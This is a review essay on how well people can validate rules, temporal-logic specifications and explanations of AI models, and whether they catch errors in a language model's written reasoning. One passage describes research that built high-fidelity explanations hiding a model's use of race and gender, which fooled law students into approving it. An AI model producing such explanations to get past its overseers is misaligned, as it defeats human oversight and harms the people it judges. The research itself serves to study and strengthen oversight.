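All three versions approve the same applicants. The long nested version repeats "no recent default" unnecessarily, so it differs from the flat version only in its brackets. Any difference in results between those two must come from nesting, and any difference between the two nested versions from the extra condition. Indented lists would stop people from ignoring the brackets, and a second round with one-line formulas could then measure how much harm ignoring them does.

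Repetition itself might confuse people. Ajami and colleagues decided against padding their shorter code to equalise length because programmers would wonder what the extra lines were for. Repeating a relevant condition seems less distracting than adding meaningless ones, and the researchers could warn participants that some rules repeat conditions.

The experiment would also need larger rules than the bank's, with perhaps six layers and 30 or more mentions, and several rules at each size. It should test both validation and simulation, because the best form could differ between them. For example, an overseer can quickly confirm the policy on defaults in the short nested rule, where it comes first, but has to find the same condition 20 times in a flat list of 20 rules.

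Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 93% to 90% takes about 1,350 answers for each version, by a rough calculation that treats answers as independent. Booth and colleagues' design provided 150 to 225 answers for each of its eight forms, so a direct comparison of two forms could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

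## Can people tell whether a rule is safe in every case?

Booth and colleagues' participants were right 93% of the time about whether an agent would act in a given situation. People do much worse at judging whether a rule gives an acceptable result in every situation, which is what someone needs to know before approving the rule for use.

### One bad case or none at all

An overseer needs only one example to show that the bank's original rules break its policy on recent defaults. To show that the repaired rules comply, the overseer has to rule out a violation for every kind of applicant, and each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of kinds. With 20 facts, checking every kind at ten seconds each would take 364 eight-hour days.

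Spot checks are a poor substitute for checking every case. Suppose every combination of yes-or-no facts is equally common among applicants, and a fault affects only those with one particular combination of five facts, which is one applicant in 32. An overseer who checks 100 random applicants has a 4% chance of missing the fault. If the combination involves ten facts, the fault affects one applicant in 1,024 and the chance of missing it is 91%.

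Overseers can often rule out many cases at once, as in the bank's nested repair, where "no recent default" comes first. But they have to find such a shortcut, and a rule may not have one as convenient.

Computer scientists describe the problem in terms of satisfying assignments, which are combinations of true and false that make a formula true. The bank's policy fails if anything satisfies

recent default ∧ approve

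Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, explain why it is easier to prove that some combination of values satisfies a set of conditions than to prove that none does. One example proves that such a combination exists, and anyone can check it quickly. Finding a few combinations that fail doesn't prove that none exists, because another might succeed. Most computer scientists believe that no method can always prove quickly that none exists. Programs called solvers can do the search, but many overseers will have only the rules to work from.

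### Looking for a combination that works

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of search into a puzzle about light bulbs. Each bulb had three switches and lit up if at least one of them was in the right position. The switches were linked, so a setting that lit one bulb could turn off another. There were five variables to set, giving 32 combinations. Participants had up to 110 seconds to decide whether any combination would light all the bulbs.

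Participants were right 87% of the time and took about a minute on average. When a solution existed, their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter of what they were when there was none. If the solution were a bad case that an overseer was looking for, people would be more likely to miss a real fault than to report one that didn't exist.

Extra bulbs slowed people down but did not make them significantly less accurate. Accuracy depended more on how tightly the bulbs constrained the answer. The hardest puzzles had an intermediate number of bulbs, at which a random puzzle is about as likely to have a solution as not. Puzzles were easier with few bulbs, when almost any setting works, or with many, when almost none does. The length of a rule set may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is to validate.

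People did not show this tendency to miss solutions in two other puzzles, one about finding a short route between cities and one about packing valuable items under a weight limit. In their later study, Franco and colleagues again found no such tendency in the packing puzzle. The light-bulb puzzle is the closest of the three to a rule made of "and", "or" and "not", but the results differed between puzzles, so people may not always search in the same way.

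Time pressure makes the search less thorough. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave 30 people puzzles in which exactly one of eight combinations satisfied six conditions. After training, participants had between 1.25 and 5 seconds for each puzzle. The less time they had, the more they relied on habitual answers, including the one that had most often been correct. These time limits are far shorter than any real review, but a hurried overseer might look for faults only where they had found them before.

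### Rules about time

The bank's rules concern facts that hold at one moment. Rules for a robot have to cover sequences of events, and engineers often write them in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give two readable examples:

- lock acquired → eventually (lock released)
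- not (cookie) until homework done

The first means that if the lock is acquired, it is later released. Strictly, it covers only a lock acquired at the start, and it needs "always" in front to cover any acquired later. The second means that a child can't have a cookie until the homework is done. It also requires the homework to be done eventually, so a child who never does it breaks the rule even without eating a cookie.

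A trace is one possible sequence of events, and a specification is a formula that allows some traces and forbids others. Validating a specification means judging whether every trace it allows is acceptable. Even a robot with two possible moves at each step has more than a billion traces over 30 steps.

Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds measurements and time limits to temporal logic. A formula might require a height to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Algorithms can learn such formulas from data, and researchers often describe the results as interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence in 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. Three cited relevant social science, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

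In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger search of explainable AI in general. Of 18,254 papers, they found 128 (0.7%) that had tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they examined only papers with phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and they did not search for "user study". They point out that even if the share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%.

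### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran the test themselves with a version of capture the flag. The blue team has to cross a grid, pick up a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. A specification restricts the plans that blue can follow, and it is valid only if blue wins with every plan that meets it.

A specification might require a blue player to reach the flag within 20 steps, get home within 40, and avoid the red players for the first 20. Many plans that meet it will win, but it is invalid because it also allows the blue player to run into a red player on the way home. Like the bank's guarantor rule, it is missing a condition.

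The researchers recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that engineers use to specify and check systems. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications and rated their confidence in each answer. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and a nesting depth of 2 to 4. They appeared as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. There were three possible answers:

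- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid because some plans that meet it lose.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Guessing at random would score 33%. However, half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants showed a strong affirmation bias, meaning they tended to judge specifications valid. They judged most valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Half of the specifications were valid and overall accuracy was 45%, so accuracy on the invalid ones must have been below about 40%. People may have rejected more of the invalid ones than this suggests, because rejecting a specification for the wrong reason counted as an error. Even so, an overseer with this bias would tend to approve unsafe rules.

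The size, depth and format of a specification had no significant effect on accuracy. People preferred the English text but did not do significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the main difficulty. Errors tended to increase slightly with size and depth, and Siu and colleagues suspect that stronger influences hid the effect of complexity. Accuracy was also so low that complexity could not have reduced it much further.

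People's confidence was almost useless for judging whether their answers were right. People without a background in formal methods were only very slightly more confident when they were right. People with that background were highly confident overall, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28).

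### Stopping at the first good plan

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for a single winning plan and stop when they find one, which would explain the pattern of errors. Someone who works this way will correctly accept every valid specification, but will also wrongly accept any specification that allows both winning and losing plans. They will reject a specification only if they can't find a winning plan.

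The researchers also mention a general preference for positive answers, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. But in the light bulb experiment, people's most likely mistake was to answer "no", meaning that no solution existed, and a general preference for "yes" would have produced the opposite mistake. Ending the search too early could explain the errors in both experiments, although people stopped in the light bulb experiment because they had not found a solution and in the other because they had found something.

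If this explanation is right, an overseer who tries a rule on a few sensible applicants and sees sensible decisions will be reassured, even though those decisions don't show that the rule is safe in every case. The overseer needs to start from the bad outcome and look for a case that produces it. At the bank, this means imagining an applicant with a recent default and looking for a way the rule could approve their loan.

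### Does making people show their work help?

In *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues from the same laboratory tested whether people would do better if they had to construct examples. Constructing examples is a form of active learning, in which students do something with the material as well as reading it. In a simpler version of the game, the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

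The researchers divided participants into three groups. One group only answered the questions. The other two had to draw three winning plans that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing plan that met it before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software also checked each plan and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
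| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans took about twice as long, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But the analysis included only 13 to 15 people per group, so the experiment would probably have missed even an improvement of ten percentage points.

Most of the apparent improvement in overall accuracy, from 45% in the earlier experiment to 65% in this one, disappears when the two experiments are compared directly.

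| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55, with 43 in the main analysis |
| Answer options | 3 | 2 |
| Chance level | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Nesting depth | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Answers people knew, if they guessed the rest at random | 18% | 30% |

The last row is a rough correction, because people who guess do not choose evenly between the options. The remaining gap could easily come from other differences. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who gave up and four they had asked to think aloud. With only two options, participants also couldn't lose marks by rejecting a specification for the wrong reason.

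Without feedback, 34% of the plans that people drew did not meet the specification, although the instructions required people to meet it. Some plans broke a time limit by one step, and others ignored parts of the specification. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 plans.

People who wrongly accepted an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn plans that met it than people who correctly rejected it, perhaps because they had found winning plans and assumed that the other plans it allowed would win too. Some of the people who rejected it had apparently found a "losing plan" that the specification did not allow, so they were right by accident. A bank that asks its overseers for a counterexample should therefore check the counterexample too.

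Hurley and colleagues did not find a significant affirmation bias. Having to look for examples may have weakened the bias, or the study may have been too small to detect it. It is therefore less well established than the low accuracy, which appeared in both experiments. Size and depth again had no significant effect, although four participants mentioned trouble with nesting.

One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught and checked whether the specification allowed this. If it didn't, the robot could lose only by running out of time. This is a good strategy because it starts from the ways the robot can fail.

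### Can people read the formulas at all?

Participants may have done badly because they misread the specifications, or because they read them correctly but did not search far enough. Studies by Ben Greenman and his colleagues help distinguish these explanations because they tested how well people understand short formulas in linear temporal logic, which has no measurements.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their study after a robotics talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% wrong and researchers 15%. When writing formulas from English descriptions, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%. Both groups made far fewer mistakes when they only judged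 whether a single trace satisfied a formula.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found the same order of difficulty in five more surveys. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging one trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the UK, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students in the UK, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
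| Researchers at a symposium and others they invited | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners in the US, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same US course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so these figures do not show that the UK students knew more than the researchers. Someone guessing would judge a trace correctly 50% of the time but would almost never write a correct formula.

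Language models can now do some of the work of writing formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they draft formulas from ordinary English and explain how each part corresponds to the original requirement, so that non-specialists can check the result. People would then have the easier task of reading the formulas, but they would still have to validate them.

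Many of the errors in Greenman's surveys came from specific misconceptions. In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students in one survey and 9 of the 11 in another misunderstood "until" in the same way. In terms of the earlier example, they thought it was enough to go without cookies forever. When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out an "always", so that a rule meant for all times applied at only one moment.

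Another mistake, similar to the faulty specifications in capture the flag, is to write a formula that allows the right cases without ruling out the wrong ones. When asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people in the 2024 study wrote something equivalent to "eventually, red is on and is off from then on". This allows every trace they wanted, but also traces in which the light flashes several times before going off for good. Some of the 14 were from the symposium group, and four answers from researchers in the 2022 study contained the same mistake.

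Siu and colleagues found a milder version of their own result when they reanalysed the 2022 answers about single traces. People had more trouble recognising traces that broke a formula than traces that satisfied it.

Misreading probably explains part of the poor performance in capture the flag, particularly among people new to the logic. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since people with some training were right about single traces more than 90% of the time in three of the five surveys. The comparison is loose because the surveys used much shorter formulas and different participants. No experiment here tested the same people on both a single trace and all traces of the same specifications, which would be the best way to measure how much harder validation is.

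### A new task, an invented game and few experts

The participants in both capture-the-flag experiments were new to the task, and practice might have improved their scores. Answering ten questions did not noticeably help, since accuracy in the second experiment did not depend significantly on the order of the questions. Longer training might help more, as the UK students in 2023 answered 92% of questions about standard linear temporal logic correctly after a lecture on it. But that tested their understanding of formulas, and Siu and colleagues point out that even experts in formal methods rarely practise validation by hand. People with years of experience in the notation may therefore still have little experience of the task.

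The game was also artificial. This could have made the task harder than real oversight, because people do much better at Wason's card problem when the rule concerns what somebody may do, and a loan officer knows from experience which applicants tend to cause trouble. It could also have made the task easier, because the game defined winning precisely and the red players stayed still. Real goals are often vaguer, and the world changes more. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people cannot validate such a simple goal, they will probably do worse with a complicated one.

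The stakes were also low. Participants earned $0.67 for each correct answer in the first experiment and $2 in the second, and lost nothing if they approved a faulty specification. An overseer who might lose their job over a mistake would probably be more careful. But that caution could reduce affirmation bias by making people reject more rules, including good ones, without making them better at telling good rules from bad ones.

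The evidence on experts is the weakest. Only 13 participants in the first experiment counted as familiar with formal methods, after the researchers lowered some self-ratings that did not match people's descriptions of their experience. The second experiment had seven. Experts' confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, but with so few people, a real difference could have gone undetected. Still, another result from the second experiment also suggests that expertise does not make confidence a better guide to accuracy. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the relationship was stronger for their wrong answers than for their right ones. A bank that hired a specialist to approve its rules might get somewhat better decisions, but it could not rely on the specialist's confidence to tell which decisions to check again.

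## Do people notice when a rule-based explanation is wrong?

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments could assume that the specification they were reading was the one the players would follow. Someone reading rules fitted to a neural network cannot assume this, because the rules may describe the network badly. An explanation can be wrong in three ways, and a reader can detect only one of them from the text of the rules.

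Suppose a neural network decides on the bank's loans, and an analyst writes rules to explain it.

| What is wrong | Example | How an overseer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The rule misstates the model | The rule is "if backed, approve", but the network refuses 50 of the 500 backed applicants | Compare the rule with the network's decisions |
| The rule fits the decisions but leaves out what mattered | The network refuses everyone born abroad. In the bank's records these happen to be exactly the people with short employment, and the rule is "if employment is short, refuse" | Try the network on somebody born abroad who has long employment |
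| The rule is accurate, but the model is bad | The network refuses everyone born abroad, and the rule reports this | Read the rule |

People can spot a bad rule by reading it only if they know what a bad rule looks like. Even then, they may not know whether the network or its description is at fault. The rule "if an applicant has savings, refuse" could come from an absurd network or from an analyst's bad description of a sensible one. A rule that looks fine is even less informative, because either fault could still be present.

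### Rules that hide what the model uses

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately produced explanations that left out what mattered. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students first marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use to predict whether someone would flee or reoffend on bail. They most often chose earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Race and gender stood out as facts the model should not use.

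The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. It was itself a set of nested if-then rules, so they could show it to people directly. One of its rules classed African American men who paid no rent as risky.

An algorithm then produced three explanations of this model by searching for compact rules with high fidelity, but the researchers could exclude some facts from the rules and favor the use of others. Forty-one of the students took part in the main study. Each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

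| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students all judged the same model. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% may well be chance. The gap between the rules that mentioned race and gender and the rules that didn't is much too large to be chance. The reasons the students gave also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had told them beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this warning evidently did little to keep them from being misled.

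Nearly all the students objected to the fault when it was visible, so it would be unfair to blame careless reading for their missing it when the rules contained no sign of it. They were looking for forbidden facts, which works well for checking a model but poorly for checking an approximation of one, because the approximation can use other facts in place of the forbidden ones.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when fidelity is perfect. In their proof, two facts about each person always have the same value, much like birth abroad and short employment in the bank's records. The model uses the forbidden fact, while the explanation uses the permitted one.

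Such perfect correlations are rare, but a second theorem covers weaker ones. It says that an explanation free of forbidden facts can pass as acceptable if

E + 2R + A ≤ T

where

- E is the error of the best explanation that may use any facts,
- R is how often the real model disagrees with the closest model that avoids the forbidden facts,
- A is the fidelity lost by also keeping those facts out of the explanation of that second model, and
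- T is the largest error that the reader will tolerate.

If E is 2%, R is 3% and A is 1%, the total is 9%. A bank that accepts explanations with 90% fidelity could then approve a discriminatory model based on rules that omit the discrimination.

An explanation can be misleading without anyone intending it. When two facts are closely correlated, an algorithm may use either in its rules, and an analyst might remove sensitive facts from an explanation believing that this makes it fairer. An explanation can also attribute a decision to a fact that the model never used, as Rudin believes ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS did.

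Asking questions may help people notice when an explanation is wrong. Six students who had not taken part in the main study could explore further explanations of the model, including separate rules for defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well questioning works, and the overseer also has to think of the right question.

### Faults in plain view

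The law students had a short list of forbidden facts, which made a bad model easy to recognise. Many faults are harder to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would catch a large mistake if they could see how the model worked. The model was a linear regression, which adds up weighted facts, rather than a set of rules.

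In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw the model's weights or saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments so that both models gave the same predictions for nearly all of them.

Seeing the model's weights helped people predict its answer only when there were two weights. People who saw eight weights made worse predictions than people who saw none. On ordinary apartments, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complex, hidden one, although on average they would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

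The simple model valued each bathroom at $350,000, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

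Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who had just worked out the model's inflated price may also have used it as a starting point for their own estimate, which psychologists call anchoring.

The later experiments support the idea of distraction. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and showing them the weights then did no detectable harm. In the fourth, people no longer had to predict the model's answer, which removed that source of anchoring, but those who saw the weights still corrected the price less. When an on-screen message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference largely disappeared.

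The researchers themselves used the weights to work out what kind of apartment the model would overprice, so the fault was easy to find for someone looking for one. But most overseers are in the position of someone using the model to price one apartment after another, and would easily miss it.

Rules might distract people less than weights because they need less arithmetic. But a loan officer who applies the rules before looking properly at the applicant could become anchored in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees or rule lists could give different results.

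In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested rules by asking 45 people in the Netherlands to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose, with advice from a fictitious system. A third of the advice was wrong because some of the system's thresholds were wrong. For example, it raised the dose when the temperature was above 31°C, but the correct threshold in the experiment was 26°C.

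People first made 18 decisions and found out after each one whether they had been right. They then made 30 more without this feedback. One group saw each piece of advice with a rule that gave the threshold separating that advice from the alternative. Another group saw similar past cases with the advice, and a third saw the advice alone.

Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly improved their decisions, so much of the additional advice they followed must have been wrong. The evidence for this increase is weak for rules and much clearer for past cases. The effect of rules was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the result was affected by the researchers' decision to exclude one person in the rule group who followed the advice only a third of the time.

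The error was in the text of the rule, which stated the wrong threshold. But 31 degrees looks no more suspicious than 26, so people could only have caught the mistake by remembering what had happened in earlier cases. When a rule accurately describes a bad model, readers can spot the problem at once if the rule mentions race, but they can spot a slightly wrong number only if they know the right one.

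### Predicting the system and stating its rule

An overseer who understood the system well might notice when an explanation did not fit it. In a separate experiment with another 45 people, Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations build this understanding. People saw 18 cases with advice, all of it correct this time. They then predicted the advice for 30 new cases and said which of three facts had decided it.

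People who had seen no explanations already picked the decisive fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Those who had seen rules did significantly better at this, but not at predicting the advice. In the experiments on length, the rules stayed on the page while people answered. In this one, each rule had explained a single earlier case, so people had to remember the thresholds and apply them to new cases. Several said they found this hard. A loan officer who reads one reason per decision may similarly learn which facts the system uses without learning its thresholds.

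The rules made people feel that they understood the system better, but this feeling did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the advice (−0.01) or identified the decisive fact (0.19).

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how accurate the explanation was. They registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They used heatmaps, not rules, but the study shows what can happen to people's predictions as an explanation describes the model less accurately.

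The 200 participants, all with university degrees, saw jagged lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. One group saw the highlight in the right place, while for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. They also described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used.

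| Correctness of the heatmap | Predictions that were right | People who stated the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%, so heatmaps with 70% correctness were already almost useless. The effect of lowering correctness from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit both no change and a drop in scores of nearly 15 percentage points. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because the heatmaps were already helping so little.

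Participants' scores varied more than the averages suggest. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, and many of the rest did little better than chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%.

Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 stated the rule correctly. Of the other 11, nine described a different pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to describe it, or to use the heatmap without understanding the AI. At 85% correctness, only 8 of the 17 people who stated the rule predicted well. Simulation scores are therefore an incomplete test of an overseer, who also needs to know the rule to object to it.

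The study asked people to rate their own understanding of the AI but not whether the heatmap was wrong, so these ratings are the nearest evidence. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although the group was barely doing better than guessing and had received feedback on 20 predictions. Participants' ratings were related to their accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct. Baer and colleagues point out that self-ratings may be least informative where they would matter most.

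Accuracy might decline more gradually with rules than with heatmaps. A heatmap shows only where to look, so people still had to work out what the AI was detecting. If a set of rules has 85% fidelity, someone who applies it perfectly will predict the network's output correctly in 85% of cases. People with rules might also be more confident than people with heatmaps, because the rules give an equally definite answer in the 15% of cases where they are wrong.

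### Why a wrong rule can sound right

A reader who can't compare a rule with the model must judge the rule mostly by whether it sounds right. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) call this quality plausibility and define it as how likely a user is to accept the model. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people recruited online.

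In the main experiments, people saw two rules and said which was more plausible. Algorithms had learned the rules from data about mushrooms, traffic deaths, quality of life in cities, and films. The rules in each pair applied to a similar number of cases, but one was usually longer. The researchers chose topics that people would understand but not know well enough to tell reliably which rule was valid.

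People weakly preferred longer rules about mushrooms and cities, and had no significant preference between long and short ones about traffic or films. Algorithms that penalise length therefore don't necessarily produce the rules people find most convincing.

This preference for detail may be partly reasonable. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of an elephant. A trunk is enough to distinguish it from other animals, but a description that adds its size, thick grey skin and tusks gives a much better idea of what an elephant is. They also discuss several biases that would make people favour detail for worse reasons.

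The best known of these errors is the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of a woman called Linda, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it matches a typical case. At the loan bank, "low income, short employment and no guarantor" sounds like a typical bad borrower, so it may seem a more likely description of a refused applicant than "low income", although it can't apply to more people.

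Misunderstanding "and" could have a similar effect. A reader who takes "and" to mean "or", as people sometimes did in the experiment with coloured shapes, will think that an extra condition makes a rule apply to more people. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people for their understanding of "and". The preference for longer rules remained for mushrooms but was no longer significant for cities, so this misunderstanding may explain some of the preference but probably not all.

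A single relevant condition can also make a whole rule seem plausible. People found rules more plausible when their conditions seemed relevant, and the most relevant condition mattered more than the average relevance of the conditions. The explanation of the bail model that mentioned missed court dates included such a condition, though the model never used it. The recognition heuristic, a tendency to favour what is familiar, might have a similar effect, but the experiment on it was inconclusive.

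*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) examines twenty biases that could affect how people read rules. One is insensitivity to sample size. Suppose one rule applies to 100 films and is correct for 80 of them (80%), while another applies to 10 and is correct for 9 (90%). The second rule has the higher percentage, but with so few films its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 60% to 98%, compared with 71% to 87% for the first. When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people both a rule's percentage and the number of cases behind it, a higher percentage made the rule more plausible to them, but the number of cases had no detectable effect.

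People may also use a positive test strategy, which means testing an idea only on cases that should confirm it. Wason devised a task in which people see 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind the sequence by proposing others. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects that they go up by two might propose 3, 5, 7, hear that it fits, and become more confident in the wrong rule. An overseer could make the same mistake, and affirmation bias would make it worse.

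Most of the proposed remedies are simple. Kliegr and colleagues recommend replacing percentages with counts, such as "80 out of 100 films", because psychologists have found that people make fewer errors with counts. They also take more general suggestions from research on doctors: making decisions in groups, holding individuals accountable, and scheduling pauses so that people slow down. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest preventing misreadings of "and" by joining complete statements, as in "the applicant has a guarantor and the applicant has long employment".

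These ideas come from other fields, and Kliegr and colleagues say researchers still need to test them on machine-learned rules. Group decisions may not help much if everyone misreads a rule in the same way, as happened in the pilot study of Z users.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also propose ways to make rules more acceptable, such as having algorithms choose conditions that seem to belong together. This could help people accept good rules, but it would also make bad ones more convincing. Kliegr and colleagues have a better aim for oversight, which is to make a rule seem only as plausible as the data justify. Even that would not have protected the law students who were shown rules that didn't mention race or gender, because those rules matched the model's decisions about 98% of the time.

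## Do people find the errors in a language model's written reasoning?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often write out a series of steps before giving an answer. Suppose the bank replaces its rules with a language model, which reads an applicant's file and produces this chain of steps:

1. The applicant has a guarantor.
2. The applicant has had the same job for six years, which counts as long employment.
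3. Applicants with a guarantor and long employment are good risks.
4. So the bank should approve the loan.

An overseer can check this chain much as they would the guarantor rule. Each step should come from the file or follow from earlier steps, and if one doesn't, the conclusion lacks support. Like the rule, the chain leaves out recent defaults.

But the chain differs from a rule in two ways. Its words have no fixed meaning, so "long employment" might mean six years here and three in the next file, and the model could write step 3 and still reject the next applicant with a guarantor. The steps also may not have caused the answer. The bank's computer reaches its decisions by following the rules, whereas a language model might have given the same answer without some of the steps, or because of something not in them.

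An overseer may want to know whether the steps in a model's written reasoning are right and whether they explain its answer. People often notice a glaring error in the steps, but they are bad at working out how the text relates to what the model does. Many people never get to check the steps, because products such as ChatGPT often hide them, as *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out.

### Errors planted in the steps

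Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in reasoning about moral questions. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the original chains. Each chain discussed a photograph and a short description of a situation, and ended with a verdict that the behaviour was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers checked that the chains were sound and then planted one of three errors in some of them:

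- an omission, which removed a step that the verdict depended on
- a contradiction, which made one step conflict with another
- a hallucination, which added a plausible detail that was not in the photograph or the description

Each of 800 people on Mechanical Turk saw one chain of reasoning. They said whether it contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

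| Planted error | People who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest errors to spot, and 39% probably overstates how many people spotted them. Some people reported errors in chains that had none. If the same share would have reported an error whether or not the chain had one, only about 28% noticed the omission. Participants also didn't have to say what the error was. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which people must locate the error and identify its type.

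A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. This is a sensible way to read an argument, since people often leave out obvious steps, but it also makes readers miss real gaps. Omissions are also common in practice. When the researchers collected reasoning chains from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without planting any errors, omissions were the type of error that GPT-5.2 found most often.

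The more people agreed with the verdict, the more they trusted the system (a correlation of 0.82). People who missed a planted error trusted it about as much (3.12) as people whose chain of reasoning had no planted error (3.23). Trust was much lower among those who reported a planted error (1.99).

Each scenario had a label reflecting the consensus of earlier annotators, and half of the verdicts contradicted it. People mostly disagreed with those verdicts and reported more errors in the reasoning behind them.

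| Planted error | Errors reported when the verdict matched the label | Errors reported when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

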